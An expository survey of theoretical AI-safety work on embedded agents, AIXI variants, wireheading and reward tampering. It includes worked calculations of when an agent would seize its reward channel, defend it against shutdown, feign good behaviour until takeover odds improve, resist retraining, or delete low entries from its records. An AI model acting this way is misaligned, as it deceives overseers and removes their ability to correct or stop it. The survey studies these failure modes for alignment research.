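The need to survive also makes an agent timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became safe. The goal-seeker needs real observations to stay alive and fake ones to reach its goal. It might first look for a safe place by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but surviving is not enough to achieve its objective.

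The agent seizes its reward whether or not its policy is protected. Exposing its code gives it another reason to defend its computer.

### Editing the goal

An agent that can rewrite its code might also give itself an easier goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. The paper's other two agents correspond to the two versions of the current-reward-function agent in the causal diagrams. An *ignorant* agent plans as if its present policy will last, while a *realistic* agent predicts how the edit would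 change its behaviour.

Suppose the program wins 70% of its games now and would win 10% after the edit, because it would no longer care about winning. The hedonistic agent compares 1 with 0.7 and makes the edit. The ignorant agent expects 0.7 either way, so it is indifferent and could make the edit by accident. The realistic agent compares 0.1 with 0.7 and keeps its utility function. Everitt and Filan's paper proves general versions of all three results and notes that agents designed with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant.

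The result for realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do, and that making an edit does not change its percepts. The result also covers only changes to the agent, not changes to its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent could still alter the chessboard program to report a win. A realistic reinforcement learner would therefore protect the rule that its utility equals the reward it receives, and use the delusion box to raise that reward.

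### An agent made of bits on a tape

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's code is in the world but a computer outside the world runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that computer too. The world now carries out the agent's computations, and the agent is just part of the world's contents. Let $\pi_t$ be what that part contains at step $t$. The best agent is

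$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_1\dots\pi_{t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_1\dots\pi_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\dots\pi_t)+V(\pi_1\dots\pi_t)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The equation contains no actions, observations or rewards. It maximizes only once, over starting programs $\pi_1$ up to a certain length, and the world determines the later contents. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the starting program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice.

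They suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other. Another of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere in the grid may destroy the heart, so the best starting patch can avoid them.

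"Reward" here means a score that someone outside the world gives to the contents of a window on that world. The agent doesn't have to receive the score or represent it. The window can also change. Orseau and Ring note that the line between agent and environment may blur as soon as the two interact, and that the utility function could count the live cells in the whole grid instead of scoring a window.

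In the magic box example, if $u$ is the number on the box, the best starting program makes that number rise, and covering the camera does not help. If $u$ is the number in a memory cell, the best program fills the cell with a 1 and guards it. Whoever writes $u$ has therefore already chosen between the distal and the proximal quantity. A program may still contain a learner that compares distal and proximal models, but then the program's code determines what the learner treats as reward, and $u$ only measures how good the outcome is.

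This model drops all three boundary assumptions. Wyeth and Hutter think it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The model scores candidate programs from outside, so it does not explain how a program could reason about itself. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes follow-up work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the world. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches let such an agent put off an important task forever.

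### Goals about the modelled world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives two examples of agents that do not use the delusion box. Their utility depends on the state of the world according to a model they have learned, not on their observations.

In one example, the world consists of three hidden variables, each true or false, which normally run through a cycle of seven states. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent has sensors for two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 when it correctly guesses the third. The agent can make its sensors show anything, but altering them would not change the third variable. It would stop the agent from noticing when the cycle had gone wrong, so its guesses would gradually become no better than chance. The agent therefore does not alter its sensors.

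In the other example, a variable takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that observes the variable can predict it with certainty on three steps out of four and correctly half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If the agent fakes its observations, it averages 0.5.

In both examples, the agent needs its sensors because it cannot fully predict the world. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to observe. It would also gain nothing from faking its observations, so it would be indifferent between the two. He offers the examples as demonstrations and does not prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way.

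The designers have to describe the goal in advance, as they do when the reward is based on the agent's estimate of the number on the box. In the first example, they describe it as "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent fails if its model contains no such variable or more than one. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model has to be accurate, though he thinks an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

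Hibbard also proves that his agent would not rewrite its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes its code only for a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or write the code, so it again assumes a protected policy. His agents show that an agent with full control over its inputs can have good reason not to alter them. They are not counterexamples to Cohen's argument, because they do not maximise received reward.

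Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an intermediate design, an agent that uses its reward signal to learn a utility function. They still have to restrict which actions it can take in order to remove the incentive to wirehead.

### Rewriting the memory cell

The hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen why an agent would take over the world if it could edit its own memory, which seems far easier. Cohen accepted that, on some proximal models, setting the reward cell to its maximum would bring the maximum reward, but only while the computer stayed secure. An agent that did nothing else would expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would also have to stop them from interfering.

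Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and believes that its reward is the number in the cell. Doing the task without tampering yields 0.8 per step, for a total of 80. Overwriting the cell yields 1 per step, but people notice and shut the agent down after ten steps, so it gets 10. If the agent also tries to prevent the shutdown and succeeds with probability $q$, its expected total is $10+90q$. This is more than 80 when $q$ is greater than 7/9, or about 0.78.

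In general, if there are $N$ steps left, honest work earns $\bar r$ per step, and people react after $k$ steps, seizing the reward beats honest work when

$$q>\frac{\bar rN-k}{N-k}$$

With 1,000 steps left, the threshold is about 0.80, and it approaches $\bar r$ as $N$ grows. A longer future makes the test with the paper more worthwhile but not a risky seizure, because the agent also has more honest reward to lose. Increasing the honest reward per step raises the threshold more. If honest work earns 0.99 per step, an agent with 100 steps left needs a success rate of almost 99%.

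Cohen accepts that a short-sighted agent has little reason to take over the world, but such an agent might still tamper with its reward. With 12 steps left, for example, honest work earns 9.6, while overwriting the cell earns 10 even if the agent does nothing to prevent the shutdown.

An agent that can choose when to overwrite the cell has better plans. It could work honestly for 90 steps and overwrite the cell for the last ten, which earns 82 without any defence. It could also work honestly until it is more likely to succeed, and it would look well behaved while it waited. If $q$ is 0.5 now but would be 0.95 after 50 steps of honest work, overwriting the cell now earns 55 and waiting earns 40 + 10 + 40 × 0.95 = 88.

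All these figures count each step after a shutdown as a reward of zero. When a host asked whether the argument assumed that the agent adds up its rewards, Cohen said that an agent maximising its average reward would behave the same way. That is true only if the average includes the steps after the shutdown. If it covers only the steps when the agent is running, overwriting the cell yields 1 and honest work yields 0.8, so the agent has no reason to avoid being switched off. AIXI's interface supplies a reward at every step up to the last, whatever happens to the robot, but a computer without power receives no reward, and somebody has to decide whether to count that as zero.

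Cohen's reply does not require the agent's policy to be protected, because an agent whose code is exposed has even more to defend. The reply also depends little on which proximal model the agent holds.

| Reward equals the number... | How the agent can hold it at 1 | What it must protect | What it could let people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the camera's image | Put a picture of a 1 in front of the lens | The camera and the picture | Replace the memory chip |
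| in the memory cell | Overwrite the cell | The cell and its power supply | Take away the camera |
| that the agent's program reads | Make the program read a fixed 1 | The running program | Move the program to a new computer |

On all three models, the agent benefits from keeping people away from the machine, and a working computer helps it do so. If people offered to move the agent to a new computer as a compromise, an agent that believes its reward is the value in the memory cell would refuse, while one that believes its reward is whatever its program reads could accept. On a literal reading of the camera model, the agent does not need to stay switched on if something else protects the camera and the picture. Shutdown is a loss on that model only if a reward has to reach a running program to count.

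Luca, one of the hosts, asked whether the danger comes from the ambiguity about reward or from the possibility that people will interfere. Cohen replied that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power, to make sure the world goes well. With a magic box, that would by definition be good behaviour. Self-defence alone therefore does not distinguish the two models, which differ in what the agent defends.

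### Rewriting hypotheses and records

Luca also suggested that the agent might edit itself to accept the distal model. Cohen answered that the agent would not expect high reward from discarding hypotheses its observations had not ruled out, because one of them might be correct.

In the example with the paper, the agent gives the proximal model a probability of about 0.92 after one test, so taking the camera earns an expected 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96 per step. If the edit made it certain of the distal model, it would go back to the intended task and earn 0.8. A realistic agent predicts that the edit would reduce its reward by 0.16 per step and decides against it.

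An ignorant agent predicts that it will keep acting on its present beliefs, so it expects 0.96 with or without the edit. Cohen's reply therefore fails for an agent that does not include itself in its model of the world, because the reply requires the agent to predict how a change to its beliefs would change its actions. AIXI cannot do this. Even a realistic agent might discard some hypotheses if its memory is limited and they are unlikely to be useful enough to justify the space they take up.

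Cohen's reply that no world model would favour forgetting low rewards holds for AIXI, because AIXI sums rewards only from the present step onward. But an agent told to maximise the average of the numbers in its log can gain by deleting low ones. If the log contains 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, deleting the two lowest raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent could do this even with a perfectly accurate world model, because its objective refers to the log rather than the events recorded there.

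Unreliable memory also shortens the time an experiment stays useful. In the earlier example, with a starting probability of 0.1 for the proximal model, knowing the right model was worth 0.02 per step, and running a test could mean losing a full reward of 1. The agent has to remember the result for more than 50 steps to gain more than it could lose. If it expects its records to last only 40 steps, it should not run the test, however long it expects to exist. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) studies agents whose memory the environment can modify, and shows that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

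### The anvil problem

An agent can defend itself against shutdown only if it can predict what shutdown would do. The anvil problem is the worry that a dualistic agent might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it cannot represent the anvil as destroying the thing that makes its decisions. *The Problem with AIXI* lists three signs of this dualism in AIXI: immortalism (it expects to keep receiving percepts whatever happens), preference solipsism (its preferences concern only those percepts) and lack of self-improvement (it predicts no benefit from improving the machinery that runs it).

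AIXI can still learn to avoid many dangers. Designers could give it a low reward whenever something damages its body, much as pain works in people. A short program that fits this experience might then predict that worse damage brings lower rewards, including damage the agent has never suffered. Humans may learn in a similar way, since people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. In a discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, one commenter imagines an AIXI agent that runs on several machines in different places. Each time somebody destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act there. It could infer that losing all of them would end its rewards, which would give it enough reason to protect them.

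AIXI has more difficulty accounting for damage that changes its decisions without stopping its rewards. Suppose technicians plan to retrain an agent after 50 of its 100 steps, which would reduce its reward from 1 to 0.5 per step. A realistic agent predicts a total reward of 75 and would give up as much as 25 to prevent the retraining. AIXI assumes that it will still choose the best action at every later step, so it predicts 100 and would give up nothing. In this case, dualism makes the agent less inclined to resist retraining and therefore easier for people to correct.

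One proposed repair would let AIXI learn about this kind of damage. The agent recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past and treats any difference from the actions actually taken as a fact about the environment. If engineers interfere harmlessly with its processor during training, it can learn that events in the processor change the effects of its choices. It could then expect an anvil to change those effects permanently, even though none of its programs contains AIXI itself. Because its programs leave AIXI out, it could not exactly predict a second AIXI that it had built to help guard the reward. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI does not consider environments that contain another AIXI.

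### Does wireheading depend on dualism?

Some of AIXI's defenders reply that wireheading is a problem for every agent that learns from reward and has nothing to do with dualism. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking rewards such as food. This history supports the defenders, because rats are part of the world and their behaviour does not depend on a theory that they are outside it.

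Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner fakes its reward whether or not the world can rewrite its code. A realistic agent takes changes to its own policy into account, but this gives it no reason to leave its inputs alone. An agent can therefore wirehead even when its policy can be changed and its model includes the agent itself.

The rats are weaker evidence for Cohen's argument, which concerns an agent that works out where its reward comes from and plans how to control it. A rat only needs to press a bar, feel the effect and press it again. Hibbard cites himself as an embedded agent that plans ahead and does not wirehead. He says he avoids methamphetamine because he predicts from his model of the world that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and the people close to him, and he judges that future by what he cares about now.

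The fixed interface is harder to do without. The agents that fake their utility in Ring and Orseau's paper all have utility functions that depend on their observations, and the theory specifies in advance what counts as an observation. In Orseau and Ring's later model, which has no such inputs, a program has a reason to seize a memory cell only if someone has chosen to score that cell's contents. Engineers face the same choice when they try to prevent wireheading. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they need to build agents that do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. For a machine made of ordinary hardware, they first have to decide which signals count as reward signals.

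## Theorems about agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the world, so it learns nothing from the choice of action itself. An agent that is part of the world could learn from its own choices, because whatever shaped its surroundings may also have shaped how it tends to act. Several theorists have therefore studied agents whose hypotheses predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Including themselves in their models changes how these agents learn and sometimes how they plan.

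### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter took up the subject because Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, although people often assume that it does. They begin with an agent that keeps separate beliefs about the policy $\pi$ that produces its actions and the environment $\nu$ that produces its percepts. The prior weight of each combination is a product:

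$$w(\pi,\nu)=w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$$

With this prior, an action is evidence about the agent's policy but not about its environment. The resulting beliefs about the environment match AIXI's up to a constant factor, so the self-model makes no real difference to an agent that plans as AIXI does.

*Joint AIXI* does not separate the two. Its hypotheses predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and simpler ones start with more weight. Suppose $h$ is the history so far and the agent is considering action $a$. Before it predicts what will follow, it revises the weight of each hypothesis $\lambda$:

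$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w(\lambda'\mid h)\,\lambda'(a\mid h)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with an action as the evidence instead of a percept. People sometimes reason this way too. Someone who notices they have picked up an umbrella may conclude that they heard a forecast of rain, even if they have forgotten hearing it.

### A reward that copies the action

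Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI in a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, receives a reward equal to its choice, and observes nothing else. AIXI soon learns this rule. If the rule has a prior weight of 1/1024, the product of the probabilities that AIXI gives to the rewards it receives can never fall below 1/1024. AIXI can therefore give the correct reward a probability of ½ or less at most ten times.

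Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that for some sequences of actions, the product of joint AIXI's probabilities falls to zero, even though every reward copies the action before it. No program can generate such a sequence. One can picture an adversary who knows how joint AIXI makes predictions and picks each action to mislead it.

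Normalising joint AIXI's predictions prevents this failure. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing, and the shortfall is the probability that the history ends. Normalising divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever actions the agent takes.

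This result covers the copying environment and the adversary's sequence, so joint AIXI's mistake there is that it keeps assigning too much probability to the history ending, not that it expects the wrong reward. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the history ending. Normalising raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998.

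An agent with normalised predictions would therefore learn to predict its reward from the magic box if the box, the camera and everything else affecting the reward were deterministic. As with AIXI, the guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, so the agent may keep both the distal and proximal models if it never holds up the sheet of paper. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments, but nobody has settled the question.

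Both theorems allow any sequence of actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own. It might never choose a sequence that misleads it, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They would like to show that when joint AIXI chooses the actions, its predictions converge quickly in every environment that AIXI considers. One difficulty is that joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so none of them is guaranteed to describe its actions exactly.

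### Hypotheses that can contain the agent

A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that lets an agent and its hypotheses be programs of the same kind. Any program can query it about whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than $q$, and that second program may use the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $q$, which avoids contradictions when a program queries the oracle about itself. Suppose a program queries whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time and the answers are consistent.

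Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any finite set of outputs, there is a reflective oracle that can be approximated by a program whose guesses at each answer eventually settle. If AIXI's hypotheses can consult such an oracle, they can describe worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, but note that it still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

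Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023, an agent that keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. It chooses only its current action and uses its beliefs about its policy to predict later ones. As it learns that it will keep choosing well, it in effect plans further ahead. Catt and colleagues did not show that its hypotheses could include the policy it follows, but reflective oracles make this possible. Because Self-AIXI keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, it learns nothing about the source of its reward from its decision to hold up a sheet of paper.

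### Universes with an agent in them

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint beliefs with hypotheses powerful enough to include the agent. Each hypothesis, which they call a *universe*, gives probabilities for complete sequences of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent and everything the agent interacts with. At each step the agent updates its beliefs first on its action, by joint AIXI's rule, and then on the percept that follows. *From AGI to ASI* presents this theory as an answer to AIXI's inability to consider itself or other AIXIs as parts of the environment. Under this theory, an agent that built a copy of itself to guard its reward could learn to predict the copy.

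The convergence theorem for ordinary Bayesian agents also holds for agents that predict their own actions, if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. This condition is less straightforward here because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior can change its actions and therefore which universe is true. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity by constructing sets of hypotheses that already include the universes their agents would produce, using either a reflective oracle or a similar device they developed.

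### Learning from the decision to run a test

Suppose an agent considers two universes, one in which the distal model is correct and one in which the proximal model is, and gives each a weight of 0.5. An agent like this one holds up the sheet of paper with probability 0.2 in the distal universe and 0.8 in the proximal one. If the agent chooses to run the test, its beliefs change before it sees any result:

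$$w(\text{proximal}\mid\text{test})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

If it chooses not to run the test, the weight of the proximal universe falls to 0.2.

The agent's choice is evidence about the wiring between the camera and the computer, even though it doesn't affect the wiring, because the agent believes that the two universes tend to contain different kinds of agent. An agent using *evidential* decision theory counts this evidence when it evaluates an action, while one using *causal* decision theory counts only what the action would cause. The causal agent treats its choice as an outside intervention, so it leaves both weights at 0.5 until the reward arrives. Wyeth and Hutter describe a version of joint AIXI's mixture that updates this way, only on percepts. It predicts at least as well as both AIXI and joint AIXI, up to a constant factor.

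The test still distinguishes between the two universes. In the earlier example, a reward that matched the paper had a probability of 1 under the proximal model and 0.01 under the distal one, so observing it multiplies the odds for the proximal universe by 100. The evidential agent's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 when it chooses, and to 400:1 when it sees the result. The causal agent's odds stay at 1:1 until it sees the result, then rise to 100:1. If the reward matches the box instead, and the two likelihoods are reversed, the evidential agent's odds fall from 4:1 to 1:25.

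The result would be useless only if the choice had already ruled out one of the universes. For example, if agents in the distal universe never held up the paper, deciding to hold it up would reduce that universe's weight to zero, and no reward could raise it again.

Evidential reasoning also makes this test look more valuable. As before, honest work earns 0.8 per step, while taking the camera earns 1 in the proximal universe and 0.5 in the distal one. Assume that the test is infallible and that later choices provide no further evidence.

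| Reasoning | Reward per step without the test | Reward per step after the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Evidential | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.16 |

A test that means giving up a full reward of 1 is worthwhile for the causal agent if more than 10 steps remain, and for the evidential agent if at least 7 remain. The evidential agent counts an extra 0.06 per step because it treats its decision as favorable evidence about the wiring.

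Meulemans and colleagues defend this way of reasoning. They agree that causal reasoning suits an agent that is separate from its environment, but argue that an embedded agent's choice is itself an event in the universe, and that ignoring the evidence it provides makes predictions worse. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes its copy will make the same choice with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3-2p$, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above 0.75. A causal reasoner always defects, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the copy does.

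In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared program explains why the two choices are linked. The box example instead assumes a link between the test and the wiring, through the figures of 0.2 and 0.8. An ordinary agent with a false belief about causes could make the same predictions. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent without a self-model can learn to cooperate with its copy if it believes that its own move causes the copy's move. Similarly, an agent might believe that holding up the paper makes the reward follow the camera with probability 0.8.

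### When the true universe is missing

The box example does not meet the convergence theorem's condition. An agent that always takes the better option will certainly run the test whenever it has enough steps left, but neither universe contains an agent that certainly runs it.

This can badly mislead the agent. Suppose it holds up the paper five times, and the numbers on the paper and the box match each time. The rewards then give no evidence for either universe, but each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the proximal universe by 4. After five choices those odds have grown to 1,024 to 1, so the agent is nearly certain about the wiring just from observing its own actions.

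The problem disappears if the agent also considers a distal and a proximal universe in which agents always hold up the paper. These two universes predict its behaviour better than the original pair, so they gradually gain most of the weight. If they started with equal weights, the agent would again consider the distal and proximal models about equally likely until it used a paper with a different number.

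### How a simplicity prior links agent and world

Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between an agent and its environment by comparing a universe's weight with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\nu$ are the policy and environment that make up the universe $\lambda$. In the box example, each universe, policy and environment has a weight of 0.5, so $S=\log_2(0.5/0.25)=1$ bit. If $S$ is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment.

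The paper proves that a prior favouring short programs, in any programming language, never makes beliefs about the agent and its environment completely independent, and that $S$ has no upper limit. This is because a program for a whole universe can use the same code for the agent and its surroundings. If an agent and its environment each take 1,000 bits to describe, but 600 of those bits are the same, the universe needs only about 1,400 bits, so its weight is roughly $2^{600}$ times what independent beliefs would give it.

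The theorem does not establish whether a decision to run the test should count for or against the proximal model. Its proof constructs artificial pairs of agent and environment that share a computation, and does not involve cameras. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives another reason for caution in applying the theorem. When the hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, joint and separate beliefs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent could therefore learn to predict about equally well with either kind of initial belief, although the constant factor could still affect an early decision, such as whether to run the test.

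### Beliefs that deter the test

Joint beliefs can also stop an agent from running the test. Suppose there is a hostile universe, with a weight of 0.1, in which holding up the paper leads to rewards of zero forever. Agents in it hold up the paper on one step in 1,000. In all the other universes, agents do so on one step in 100,000. If the agent considers holding up the paper, the weight of the hostile universe becomes

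$$\frac{0.1\times0.001}{0.1\times0.001+0.9\times0.00001}\approx0.92$$

The agent then expects a reward of at most 0.08 per step from running the test, compared with 0.8 from honest work. Each step without a test slightly lowers the hostile universe's weight, but even after 1,000 of these steps, deciding to test would still raise it to about 0.8.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policy, however poor, is the best policy under some set of beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. They consider this a weakness that active exploration should overcome, but warn that random exploration is often unsafe. A designer who wanted an agent to leave its camera alone might find such beliefs useful, but the same kind of beliefs could just as easily keep the agent from harmless experiments.

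The same difficulty affects Demski and Garrabrant's example of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. These agents give every finite history a positive probability, so they never divide zero by zero. But if an agent is almost certain it will not take the five, its estimate of what would follow if it did comes mostly from the few universes in which it was likely to do so. Wyeth lists as an open problem what happens as such probabilities approach zero.

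### Choosing later actions or predicting them

An agent can have a self-model and still ignore it when planning. The main agent in Meulemans and colleagues' theory plans as though it will choose the best action at every later step, as AIXI does. Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* also has joint beliefs, but it chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. The two agents differ in the earlier example, where technicians intend to retrain an agent after 50 of its 100 steps, which would lower its reward from 1 to 0.5 per step.

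| Agent | Beliefs about itself and the world | Later actions in its plans | Total reward it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | World only | Chosen | 100 |
| Joint AIXI | Joint | Chosen | 100 |
| Meulemans and colleagues' main agent | Joint | Chosen | 100 |
| Self-AIXI | Separate | Predicted | 75 |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Joint | Predicted | 75 |

The last two figures depend on the assumption that the agent has learned how retraining would affect its actions. Only the agents that predict 75 have a reason to resist retraining.

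Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it does not behave properly there, and stay out.

An agent that allows for its own mistakes can also be too cautious. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to swim from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that it will choose to swim, it stays on the first island and never finds out that it would have swum. Similarly, an agent that expects to take each step correctly with probability 0.99 gives itself only about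 a 37% chance of taking over the camera if the plan needs 100 correct steps.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, can fail to become optimal even when the true universe is among their hypotheses. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken.

Kim and Lee (2026) take another approach, based on exploration, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. They introduce AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modelling the world. It takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random on a small fixed proportion of steps. If its hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own future rewards, then with suitable settings its expected reward is guaranteed to eventually come within any chosen margin of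 the best possible. The same method gives a result for Self-AIXI without the assumption that Catt and colleagues needed. In Wyeth's example, that assumption amounts to already knowing that the agent would swim.

AIQI has neither a distal nor a proximal model, but it may still take control of the camera. Suppose controlling the camera would yield a reward of 1 per step, honest work yields 0.8, and the chosen margin is 0.1. If AIQI always has the opportunity to take the camera, it cannot keep doing honest work forever, because honest work falls short by 0.2, which is more than the margin. This conclusion no longer follows once people have locked the agent away, because every policy is optimal when the agent's actions make no difference.

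### What happens to the reward

In all of these theories, a percept still consists of an observation and a reward, so the interface between agent and environment stays fixed. The agents may be unsure what they will do next, but they know what reward they have just received.

Meulemans and colleagues define a universe entirely by the probabilities it gives to sequences of actions and percepts. Two physical descriptions that always give the same probabilities therefore count as one universe, even if the reward is the number in a memory cell in one and in a register in the other.

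Meulemans and colleagues also explicitly exclude policies that the agent or the environment modifies, and they leave open how an agent could safely change its own decision rule or goals. They expect that the hypotheses of any practical version would probably not include the true universe. Their theory places the agent inside its own model, but it does not cover a machine whose camera, memory and decision rule can all be interfered with.

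### Goals about computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, reject the usual division between agent and environment more completely, objecting that it is not a clearly defined property of the physical universe. An agent like AIXI therefore needs bridge hypotheses, which may be longer than the laws of physics.

They also argue that AIXI's prior gives too much importance to the agent's point of view. The condition "every pixel is black" is short to describe in terms of percepts but long to describe in terms of particles. For AIXI, a hypothesis on which the laws of nature change whenever the image goes black is only a few bits longer than one on which they stay the same, so throwing a towel over the camera would leave it very unsure what would happen next. The same bias may favour the proximal model. If the agent's observation includes the image of the box, the rule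 that reward equals the number in the image requires no model of the box.

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running, and the agent locates itself by finding the inputs on which its own source code runs. The theory uses sets of probability distributions because, with single distributions, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

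The agent's goal is to minimise a loss that depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. Reward has no special role in this theory. As in Orseau and Ring's model of an agent on a tape, whoever writes the goal chooses between the distal and the proximal quantity. The loss could fall when the universe runs the computations that make up flourishing human lives, or when the agent's own program receives a 1. Covering the camera would help only in the second case. The theory still has fixed sets of actions and observations, but the agent has to infer which physical events correspond to them.

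The loss must also satisfy a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make things worse. This means that an agent that has been copied cannot be maximising the average reward of its copies. If one copy receives a reward of 1 and the universe then starts running another that receives 0, the average falls from 1 to 0.5.

The principle also implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that an agent that cares only about its own experiences can never object to the creation of another copy of itself, however badly off the copy is. But people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy considers this conflict with human preferences the most serious objection to the theory, and says that every solution found so far requires accepting something philosophically strange.

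## Learners whose reward acts by changing their weights

AIXI takes reward as an input and chooses actions by adding up the rewards it expects. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning often do neither. Such a network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an observation into a probability for each possible action. During training, a separate program scores the network's actions, and a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the weights. The network need not receive the scores as input, and there may be no scores after training.

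For these learners, the boundary between agent and environment moves. The network receives only the observation. The reward goes to the training algorithm, which then changes the network's weights, so the assumption of a protected policy fails from the start.

### A single update

The simplest methods of this kind are called policy gradients. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that they strengthen an action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

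$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

For a network with a single weight $\theta$, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,(G_t-b)\,\frac{\partial\ln\pi(a_t)}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and the derivative shows which way to move the weight to make that action more likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Many versions also subtract a baseline $b$, a typical return, so that an action becomes more likely only if the return is higher than usual.

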